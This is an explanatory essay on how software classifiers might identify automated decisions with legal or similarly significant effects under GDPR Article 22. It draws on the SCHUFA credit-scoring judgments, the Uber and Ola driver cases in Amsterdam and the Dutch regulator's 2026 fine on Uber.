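# How AI systems could recognize decisions that carry legal or serious personal effects

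## The legal threshold and what it would mean for a machine to apply it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach an outcome about a person with little or no human judgement. Much of it is trivial, as when a streaming service recommends a film and the viewer scrolls past. But a bank's fraud software can also freeze someone's current account, so that their rent payment bounces. Both outcomes may come from the same sort of statistical model, working on the same sort of data: what this customer did before, and what similar customers did next. European Union law restricts the freeze and mostly leaves the recommendation alone, mainly because of their effects on the person rather than the technology. The freeze suspends the customer's contractual right to use their money, while the recommendation leaves the viewer's rights and options unchanged.

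Legislators in several countries have attached duties to automated decisions that have legal or serious personal effects, such as a duty to let the person contest the outcome. An organisation therefore has to know which of its decisions have such effects, and if it makes millions of decisions a day, it will want software to sort them. A stakes classifier is any rule or model that labels a request, decision or action as high-stakes or not. Whether one could identify the decisions covered by the law depends on what the legal test requires.

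The EU's test is in Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. People have a right under it not to be subject to an outcome that meets three conditions at once:

1. There is a decision about them.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing". That includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
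3. The decision "produces legal effects" for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The word "right" is slightly misleading, because the standard official reading treats Article 22 as a general prohibition, which binds the organisation whether or not anybody objects. That reading is in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

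Freezing the account may well be lawful, because meeting all three conditions only means that the organisation needs an exception and the safeguards that go with it. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions fraud monitoring as something a law could authorise.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on the software's decisions. The Working Party ruled this out by counting human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also look at all the relevant data. In the group's example of an online loan, Article 22 applies if an algorithm makes the decision and sends it to the applicant, but not if a person decides with the help of an automated profile. The refusal email could be word for word the same in both cases, so checking this condition requires knowing how the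 lender staffs and runs its process.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule back to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, which, among other things, barred judges from judging someone's behaviour based on automated processing alone. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive took up the idea and set a threshold of seriousness, covering decisions without legal effects only if they met the test "significantly affects". The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, changed the wording to "similarly significantly affects", and the Working Party concluded that the effect must be about as weighty as a legal one. The usual justification for the rule, as Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* puts it, is that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision". The United Kingdom has since replaced its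 copy of Article 22 with a more permissive version.

The EU may loosen its own rules on automated decisions. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, one of which concerns the contract exception. Under the 2017 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if another effective and less intrusive method exists. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, explains that under the proposal the existence of a human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. The compromise text described in the Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but accepts the looser reading of "necessary". National governments settled their negotiating position in October, and the European Parliament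 was still discussing the package in mid-November. The debate is about when an organisation may automate a serious decision, not how serious the effect must be.

### How serious is serious enough

Legal effects are the easier part of the threshold to recognize. The Working Party included anything that changes a person's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. Its examples include a cancelled contract, refusal of entry to a country, denial of citizenship, and "entitlement to or denial of" a social benefit such as child or housing benefit. Granting a benefit therefore counts as well as refusing one, so a classifier trained to detect only unfavourable decisions would miss the grants.

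Recital 71 gives two examples of effects that are not legal but comparably serious: the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" and online recruitment in which no human takes part (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Applicants usually have no legal right to the loan or the job, so a refusal takes no right from them, but they do lose an opportunity that can shape the next several years. The recruitment example is about to get more attention, since EU data protection authorities have chosen automated hiring decisions for their 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

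Two examples do not make a test, so the Working Party offered criteria. A decision is significant enough if it has the potential to:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on them; or
- at the extreme, lead to their exclusion or to discrimination.

The word "potential" is useful to anyone building a classifier, because the classifier can assess what a decision could do without waiting to see whether, for example, a rent payment bounces. The criteria are much less helpful on how serious the effect must be. The first explains "significantly affects" by using "significantly" again, and the authorities admitted that it is "difficult to be precise" about the threshold. Instead, they said that decisions about someone's finances (such as eligibility for credit), access to health services, employment, or access to education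 "could" qualify.

The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*, a short answer for the general public, shows how much depends on that one adverb. The Commission writes that processing can significantly affect someone if it "influences their personal circumstances, their behaviour or their choices". This is fine as a summary for readers with common sense, but it would be a very poor instruction for a machine. Even a film recommendation is meant to influence a choice, so a model that applied the sentence literally would flag nearly every recommendation and advertisement it came across.

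Advertising is where the Working Party went furthest in describing the boundary. In its view most targeted advertising stays below the threshold. Its example is an advert for a mainstream online fashion shop, aimed at women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35 who are likely to be interested in clothes. Four factors can push an advert over:

- how intrusive the profiling is, including whether the advertiser tracks people across websites, devices and services;
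- what the people concerned expect and want;
- how the advert reaches them;
- whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

The group gives the example of a person in financial difficulties who keeps getting adverts for high-interest loans, signs up, and sinks further into debt. Someone comfortably off could see the same advert and be little affected. The difference between the two cases lies mostly in the advertiser's data, the targeting rule and the recipient's bank balance, so a classifier that reads only the advert's wording will give both the same label.

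The Working Party thought personalised pricing could also qualify where a prohibitively high price effectively bars someone from a good or service. It described a hypothetical card company that cuts a customer's credit limit because of the behaviour of other people who live in the same area and use the same shops. Because the customer's own record is spotless, nothing in it would indicate that a serious decision was coming.

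The European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, addresses online platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). (The DSA is the EU's Digital Services Act.) The board does not rule out that showing a user particular content through a recommender system can be a "decision" under Article 22, notably when the consequences can be serious. A film recommendation is unlikely to qualify, but a feed that keeps serving extreme dieting videos to a teenager with an eating disorder seems much more likely to, though the software may be no different in kind. Assuming that recommendations are ordinary is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it should not be treated as a rule.

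### Three different things to classify

Recognising high-stakes decisions can refer to any of three software tasks, which differ in the information the classifier receives.

One approach is to classify a whole system before anyone switches it on. For the bank, the questions are whether its fraud software can freeze accounts and whether an employee with real authority reviews each freeze first. People can take their time over this and consult design documents and staff rotas. The Working Party recommended that organisations unsure whether Article 22 covers their plans carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates. It wanted them to record in the assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

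Another task is to classify a single decision about one person, such as whether freezing a particular customer's account had a significant effect on them. That depends on details such as whether it was their only account, how long the freeze lasted, and whether their wages were in it, so a label for the whole system does not settle the matter. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines decision processes with several stages, some manual and some automated, and points out that an organisation may automate the outcome for only some people. Suppose the bank's staff review most freezes properly, but software alone handles those that come up at night. Describing the system as "human-reviewed" would be accurate for most freezes but wrong for the ones made at night.

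It can even be hard to tell who made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo notes.

The remaining task is to classify a single request or action while a model is running, such as a customer's question to a bank's chatbot or an AI agent's pending call to the function that locks an account. The classifier has perhaps a second, and its input is some text and maybe the name of a function. It usually has no information about the customer's other accounts or whether an employee will review the case afterwards. The request may also involve no decision in the legal sense. If a landlord asks a chatbot to compare two rental applications, then thinks the matter over and chooses, the landlord has made the decision personally and Article 22 would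 not apply. The request still concerns something serious, and a cautious developer might want the model to treat it that way.

Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on another. A model may be excellent at recognizing messages about serious subjects such as housing, yet be unable to determine whether anyone made a decision, whether a machine made it alone, or how it affected the tenant.

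A stakes classifier can miss a case by labelling a high-stakes decision ordinary, or raise a false alarm by labelling an ordinary decision high-stakes. If an organisation relies on the label to decide who gets the legal safeguards, a missed case means that someone loses an account or benefit, or has a job application rejected, without the human review they were owed. A false alarm takes up staff time and causes delay. When the classifier labels decisions one at a time, each missed case leaves one person unprotected, but if it labels a whole system ordinary before launch, everyone the system seriously affects goes without the safeguards.

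Setting the classifier to flag anything doubtful reduces missed cases, which look like the worse error, but it also gives reviewers more false alarms. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 have a significant effect, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on serious and ordinary decisions alike. It catches 95 of the serious ones and misses 5, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Reviewers then have 590 cases to check, about five in six of them false alarms. Tired reviewers who have learned that most flags are false will start clicking "approve", and their review will become the token gesture that the Working Party refused to count as human involvement.

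These figures also depend on knowing whether each of the 10,000 decisions meets the legal threshold. That is reasonable to assume for a refused housing benefit, but the authorities have said only that decisions like the loan advert or the teenager's feed "could" or "may" meet it. Whether flagging one of those was a false alarm can remain unsettled until a regulator or court rules on a similar case.

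## The SCHUFA credit score: when a number counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information about how likely people are to pay what they owe. The information includes a score, which SCHUFA's software calculates for each person from how others with similar characteristics behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

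SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weighting as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to its clients, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that it could.

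### How a prediction became a decision

SCHUFA's argument has some merit, since the company could not itself refuse a loan and a bank is free to ignore its score. The Court tested the argument against each of the three conditions in Article 22.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Because Article 22 covers more than legal effects and Recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure", the judges concluded that the concept was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. On this reading, a score can count as a decision even if it isn't a yes or no and someone else makes the final choice.

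The Court dealt with the condition about automation in one paragraph. Everybody agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated. The Court looked at how SCHUFA made the score rather than how the bank handled the application, so a bank employee who reads every file does not automatically take the score outside Article 22. That depends on whether the employee ever departs from the score.

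To assess the effect on the person, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Such a score affects the applicant significantly "at the very least", so the judges did not need to decide whether it also had a legal effect.

The CJEU then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation, and the safeguards in Article 22 would not bind it. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, because its score would not be a decision, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court saw a risk that companies would use this gap to get around the law.

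The court held that an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. This phrase sounds looser than its equivalent in German, the language of the case. The German term is *maßgeblich abhängen*, which means roughly "to depend decisively". The English text comes closer to this elsewhere, with the phrase "determining role". If a lender gives the score some weight along with many other factors, the score may well not count as a decision.

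### One score, two recipients

Suppose an agency gives a woman a score of 86%. A bank requests it because she has applied for a €10,000 loan. The bank's staff read every application, but they have refused 98 of the last 100 applicants who scored below 90%. A furniture shop requests the same score because it is choosing who will receive its catalogue, and its software drops everyone below 90%. (Whether data protection law would let the shop buy the score for that purpose is a separate matter.)

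The agency sends the same score, 86%, to the bank and the shop. The score is very probably a decision when it goes to the bank, since refusal nearly always follows and she loses the loan. It almost certainly is not one when it goes to the shop, because she can still buy a sofa there at the same price. Yet the shop depends on the score more than the bank does, because its software makes no exceptions. A stakes classifier would therefore have to check both how far the recipient's action depends on the score and how much that action matters to the person, since measuring dependence alone would rank the catalogue above the loan.

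Neither fact is part of the score. The agency knows which client asked, and often the client's industry, but this can be a poor guide. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, lists the scores that SCHUFA had passed on about one woman. On one day in July 2023, one company received four of them, two of a type made for banks and two of a type made for mail-order businesses. To label its scores reliably, an agency would need clients to report what they decided and why.

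### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

Within two weeks of the CJEU's judgment, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the court had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. German courts have since reached opposite results, largely because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

The woman in the Bayreuth case had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. SCHUFA argued that she had to prove that a particular client had based a particular refusal on its score. LG Bayreuth presumed that clients who pay for scores rely on them, and left SCHUFA to rebut this. The court thought it highly unusual for a company in a largely automated mass business to re-examine a refusal individually after a bad report. The woman still had to show that each client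 had refused her something specific. SCHUFA offered no evidence of how its clients decided, so it lost on this point, and the court awarded her €3,000 in damages.

In that case, the woman's own bank had also refused her a loan, even though SCHUFA had sent it no score. People with bad scores tend to have other problems that lenders can see, so a refusal that follows a bad score may have a different cause, and the presumption would then be wrong.

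Other lower courts have taken a broad view. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey of the German rulings, reports that the regional court in Bamberg used the score's commercial use and letters from banks to infer in March 2025 that the score was a determining criterion. The score did not have to be the only reason. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* describes a Bremen case in which judges awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance.

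The higher regional court in Munich has been much stricter. OLG München's *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025) is a February notice that the court intended to dismiss an appeal in the case of a man who wanted a credit agency to stop all automated scoring of him. The judges noted that the CJEU had never examined whether banks follow scores, because the Wiesbaden court had stated in its question that they do. They doubted that banks do so for most loans, since German law also requires lenders to consider factors such as income and assets. Under their test, a court must check in each case whether the person deciding still has a choice, or whether anything besides the score can influence the result.

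The agency reported the man's missed payments to lenders along with his score. The Munich judges thought the missed payments alone would often be enough for a refusal. They added that he could have named the bank employee who handled his application as a witness, but he had not even identified a specific contract he lost because of the score. A different panel of the court asked for the same kind of proof in OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025). OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), from September, involved another claimant, who did produce three refusals, including one for an instalment loan. The court still planned to dismiss his appeal, partly because he had not shown why he was refused.

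Anyone building a classifier faces the same choice as these judges, because the classifier must output a label even though evidence of what the recipient did will often be missing. The Bayreuth court in effect treats a bad score sent to a paying client as a decision until someone shows otherwise, which will produce false alarms. The Munich court in effect doesn't count the score as a decision until someone proves the client relied on it. That approach will miss cases because the proof is usually in the bank's files.

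Germany's Federal Court of Justice could settle at least part of this. Ad Hoc News (2026) reported that at a hearing on 18 June 2026 about what SCHUFA must disclose, the judges took the preliminary view that calculating a score does not necessarily count as automated decision-making. The court scheduled its ruling for 21 October.

The courts also have to decide which uses of the score are serious. The February notice from OLG München discusses mail-order shops, where a bad report usually means the customer must pay in advance instead of by invoice. The judges did not consider this a significant effect, because the shop only withholds a favour that nobody is entitled to. That seems right for the customer they had in mind, who is willing and able to pay, but less obviously right for someone whose washing machine breaks a week before payday. The lack of an entitlement also cannot be decisive,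 since refused loans would then not count as significant either.

In Austria, people have challenged scores used for everyday services. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the country's data protection authority, ruled on a complaint against both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. Complaining about both companies is a sensible response to the CJEU's judgment, because the agency knows how it calculated the score and the supplier knows what it did with the result.

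Another Austrian dispute led to the CJEU's main ruling on what people can find out about such a score. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. LG Bayreuth made this requirement specific enough to program by ordering SCHUFA to state, for each item of data it had used, what the score would have been without that item. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden also required an individual explanation in November 2025, for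 a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

### Staying outside the rule

An agency that wants to avoid Article 22 can try to change how its clients use the score, or at least what they promise to do with it. SCHUFA told LG Bayreuth that its contracts forbid clients to process the score further by automated means, but this did not persuade the court. Such a clause would still allow a clerk to read the score off a screen and refuse the loan without considering anything else.

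OLG München suggested a stricter clause requiring clients to promise that they will also give other factors decisive weight and never base a decision solely on a bad score. If clients kept that promise, the score would no longer be decisive and applicants would be better off. But the agency would have trouble checking whether they did. A classifier that relied on the contract would label every score ordinary, even if the bank kept refusing 98 out of 100.

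The Munich agency also stopped producing scores about the claimant during his lawsuit and sent clients only the data it had stored. Without a score, the agency made no decision about him, but lenders could still see the missed payments and might refuse him a loan. The claimant objected to the block on scoring.

SCHUFA has since replaced its scoring model. The old one used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, according to Blasek (2025), while PwC Legal lists 12 factors for the new one, such as the number of credit cards someone holds and the age of their oldest credit account. This makes the score much easier to explain but does not affect whether a bank follows it. SCHUFA dates the start of its transparency drive to 2022, before the judgment, so the change was not simply a reaction to it.

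German legislators have instead chosen to permit scoring under conditions. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, describes a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, applying from November 2026. This law could bring scoring under Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. The CJEU had left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the older section 31 was sufficient for that exception, and the Bayreuth judges thought it was not.

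### Does every influential input become a decision?

A score can be a decision, but the conditions in Article 22 exclude much of the other material in a loan file, which might include a payslip, a landlord's reference or a fraud warning. A reference that a landlord wrote personally is not automated processing, however much the bank relies on it. Influence on the outcome is also not enough, and the German ruling *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that a mere possibility that the score affected the outcome does not meet the test.

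The fraud warning is a harder case. If software generates it and the bank refuses nearly everyone it flags, the CJEU's reasoning seems to cover it, and a single refused loan could then involve automated decisions by two or three companies. This expansion is defensible because each company can cause the application to fail on its own and knows something about the refusal that the others do not.

The same system can also produce some scores that effectively decide the outcome and others that are only one input. A poor score may nearly always lead to refusal, but the bank may still refuse an applicant with a good score after checking their income and existing debts. A classifier would therefore have to look at the individual score and the recipient's cut-off rather than label the whole system "decisive" or "not decisive".

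The objection is strongest on how much dependence is enough. The CJEU did not put a number on "almost all cases", and Colorado's legislators left a similar question open with their phrase "materially influences". A refusal rate can also overstate how much a bank relies on the score. Suppose 1,000 people with poor scores apply to a bank, and it refuses 970 of them. If 900 of the applicants have an unpaid debt on record, and the bank refuses everyone with such a debt regardless of score, then the score could have made a difference only to the other 100. The bank refuses 70 of those and lends to 30.

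To measure properly how much a decision depends on the score, someone would have to rerun the same applications with a different score and everything else unchanged. A bank with automated processing could do this in an afternoon, but neither the agency nor the applicant can.

### What the proposed amendment would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would reword Article 22 to begin with what organisations may automate instead of with a person's right. It would also loosen the contract exception. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that these changes could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit.

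National governments accepted the looser exception but not the new wording. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the restructuring from an early compromise text. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. On the contract exception, it adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's list of its main points on the GDPR, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, includes the definition of personal data and the use of sensitive data to train AI, but not a new threshold for automated decisions.

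Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May draft changes the significance condition, so the "draws strongly" test would still apply under either. The looser contract exception would help banks more than credit agencies. A bank that automatically refuses a loan could argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant. SCHUFA has no contract with the applicant, and LG Bayreuth ruled out the exception for that reason. On that reading, SCHUFA would still need the applicant's explicit consent or a law such as section 37a.

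## Uber and Ola drivers: sorting one platform's decisions by seriousness

Arguments about credit scoring concern what a lender does with the score an agency sends it. A ride-hailing platform makes decisions about the same driver every few minutes. When a driver in London opens the Uber app, software chooses which trips to offer her and sets the price of each one. It also averages her passengers' ratings and checks her driving for signs of fraud, such as a detour that raises the fare. If it flags possible fraud, it may block her account. At Ola, a rival company from India, software could also deduct money for a trip it classified as invalid.

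All these decisions concern one person working under one contract, so they are a good test of how judges rank effects by seriousness. Amsterdam's district court ranked them on 11 March 2021 in three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ranked them differently in the same disputes on 4 April 2023. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts automatically.

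### Why the drivers had to prove a serious decision

The drivers mostly worked in London. Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union helped them sue in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The drivers mainly wanted to know how the software worked. According to the academic blog EU Law Analysis (2021), one reason was that a high degree of algorithmic control could help prove they were employees.

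The appeal court read the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions narrowly, to cover only decisions that meet all the conditions in Article 22. A driver who wants an explanation of the matching software must first show that it works without real human involvement and affects drivers seriously. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the three appeal rulings, Metikoš (2023) argues that the provision's wording also allows a broader reading. Austria's data protection authority had granted a similar request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš worries about cases where a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part, because under the narrow reading nobody has to explain the algorithm.

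The narrow reading is inconvenient for drivers, but it helps anyone studying the threshold because the judges had to examine the platforms' systems one at a time. It also meant that after a finding of "significant", the company had to provide an explanation but didn't have to abandon its whole way of working. Judges may be more willing to call a decision serious when the company only has to explain it.

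### The district court's ranking

Uber assigns trips with what it calls batched matching. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the system groups the closest drivers and passengers and then finds the best pairings within the group. Nobody seriously disputed that this was automated. The district court accepted that matching had some influence on how a driver's contract with Uber worked in practice, but found no legal or similarly significant effect.

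The court took the same view of trip assignment at Ola. As EU Law Analysis reports, it also placed Ola's "earning profile" of each driver and its detection of irregular trips below the threshold. The judges regarded Ola's "fraud probability score" for drivers as profiling but saw no evidence that an automated decision followed from it. SCHUFA later made much the same argument about its credit scores.

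Only Ola's deductions and penalties met the test. If the software classified a trip as invalid, it could withhold money from the driver without anyone checking first. The court reasoned that this was a sanction affecting the driver's rights under the contract.

This ranking makes more sense by entitlement than by money. The platform owes a driver the fare for a completed trip, but not the next passenger. Ranked by money, the order would be reversed, because a deduction might be worth a few euros while the matching software controls access to nearly everything a driver earns through the app. A classifier that flagged only losses above, say, €500 would miss the deduction, even though the law sets no minimum amount for a legal effect.

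Entitlement cannot be the whole test, however, because it would also exclude refused loans. Drivers have no right to the next trip, so matching has no legal effect, but it may still affect them about as seriously as a legal effect would.

The remaining case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected them of fraud. Losing the account is serious for someone who drives for a living, but the drivers lost on the condition about automation because the district court found that humans had been involved. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary by a foundation that collects information on wages and labour law, Uber's software detected possible fraud, and two employees of its risk team then both had to agree before an account was closed.

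In a separate judgment on 24 February 2021, fifteen days before these three, the same court declared that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts by solely automated decisions. It ordered Uber to take the drivers back, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) recounts. The court gave this judgment by default because Uber had not appeared to defend itself. The judges had not heard about any employees who reviewed the cases, so the different results do not show that the court contradicted itself about what counts as human involvement.

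### Where the appeal court disagreed

The drivers did much better on appeal. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the decisions that met the legal test included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

| Decision | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
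|---|---|---|
| Assigning rides (Uber and Ola) | Automated, but no significant effect | Solely automated, with a significant effect |
| Setting prices (Uber) | No significant effect found | Solely automated, with a significant effect |
| Averaging passengers' ratings (Uber) | No significant effect found | Solely automated, with a significant effect |
| Fraud probability score (Ola) | Profiling, but no sign that an automated decision followed | Solely automated, with a significant effect |
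| Earning profile (Ola) | No significant effect | Used in automated decisions with a significant effect |
| Deductions and penalties (Ola) | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Apparently not in dispute |
| Closing accounts over suspected fraud (Uber) | Not solely automated, because two employees had to agree | Solely automated, with a significant effect |

(The entry for deductions is an inference. WageIndicator's *April 2023* gives the fraud score, the earning profile and the allocation of journeys as the subjects of the Ola appeal, so the lower court's finding on deductions seems to have stood.)

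Both courts found that software assigned rides and set prices, but they disagreed about how much this affected drivers. The lower court saw some influence on how the contract was carried out. The appeal court gave more weight to the effect on drivers' earnings, which depend on how many trips they get and what each trip pays. It also found, in a passage quoted by the British trade publication TaxiPoint, that Uber evaluated personal aspects of drivers to analyse or predict "their job performance, reliability and behaviour". Uber therefore had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set pay and distribute work.

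The courts disagreed over whether to assess Ola's fraud score and earning profile separately from the decisions they informed. A fraud score has no effect on a driver by itself, and the district court had found no automated decision that followed from it. The appeal court considered how the platform used the information. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from an organisation that backed the drivers, Ola had to disclose how it used both the score and the profile in its automated allocation of work. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for credit scores eight months later. Ola's case was easier because the same company calculated the score and acted on it, so no evidence was needed from a separate company such as a bank.

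On closed accounts, the appeal court considered the same risk team as the district court but expected more proof that its review was real. The judges noted that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge, and concluded that there was "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention". According to WageIndicator's summary of the appeal, Uber had also had no personal contact with the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, reports that the court saw the human review as merely symbolic.

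A stakes classifier that works from a company's records would have trouble applying the appeal court's test. The log for a closed account might show two employee names, two approvals and a time for each. That would have satisfied the district court, but the appeal court wanted to know whether those two people were competent to judge the case. The lack of evidence on this point counted against Uber, just as SCHUFA's silence counted against it in Bayreuth. A classifier built to follow the appeal court would therefore treat a deactivation as solely automated until the company supplied proof of a proper review.

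The appeal court required a fairly modest explanation. Metikoš notes that the companies had to give the factors they considered and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could withhold some details as trade secrets, but not everything. The court turned down one driver's request. Uber still did not comply in full. In October 2023, according to Eurofound, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom, plus €4,000 for each further day.

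### The €825 million fine

The AP's fine began with a different group of drivers, 171 in France, who complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The organisation took their complaints to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The AP led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber twice over the same complaint: €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers inadequately, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

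The new decision, which the AP announced on 21 August 2026, covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts when they detected suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The AP found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about what it was doing. Uber has since stopped the violations.

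Both conditions that had divided the Amsterdam courts were simple in the AP's account. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention", so there were no reviewers to assess for competence. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account can no longer earn money from rides. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income" through Uber.

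The inclusion of temporary deactivation matters most for the threshold. In March 2021, the district court found that a temporary block imposed automatically by Uber's software had no significant effect because it had no lasting consequences. The AP looked instead at the income a driver lost during the block. Both approaches have some support in the Article 29 Working Party's criteria, which mention prolonged or permanent impact but also treat a significant effect on someone's circumstances as sufficient. Ten minutes offline at a quiet time is hard to call serious under any of these criteria, while a week offline in the month when a driver's car insurance is due is much easier to call serious. The software usually cannot predict how serious the effect will be when it imposes the block.

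Uber disputes the facts as well as the size of the fine. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the company's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that Uber had never automated permanent deactivation at all. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings. La Nación's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* quotes Uber's complaint that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

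Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that low ratings had led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure covers only one year of a period that began in 2018, and it excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is a little under half the legal maximum of 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion.

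Article 22 protects each person individually, so the number of drivers affected doesn't determine whether the effect was significant, but it does matter for testing a classifier. If a platform makes millions of decisions about drivers and 126 of them are permanent deactivations for low ratings, a classifier could miss every one and still be right more than 99.99% of the time. Developers would need to test it on deactivations specifically instead of on a random sample of all the platform's decisions.

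Uber has appealed. As of 8 October 2026, no court had issued a final decision, so the AP's findings, including the one on temporary blocks, could still change.

### How far lost income helps a classifier

Loss of income is probably the easiest criterion in these cases for a machine to use, because a classifier can look for it before the platform acts. If an AI agent is about to call a function that blocks a driver's account, it can work out that the driver will stop earning without first settling whether she took a detour.

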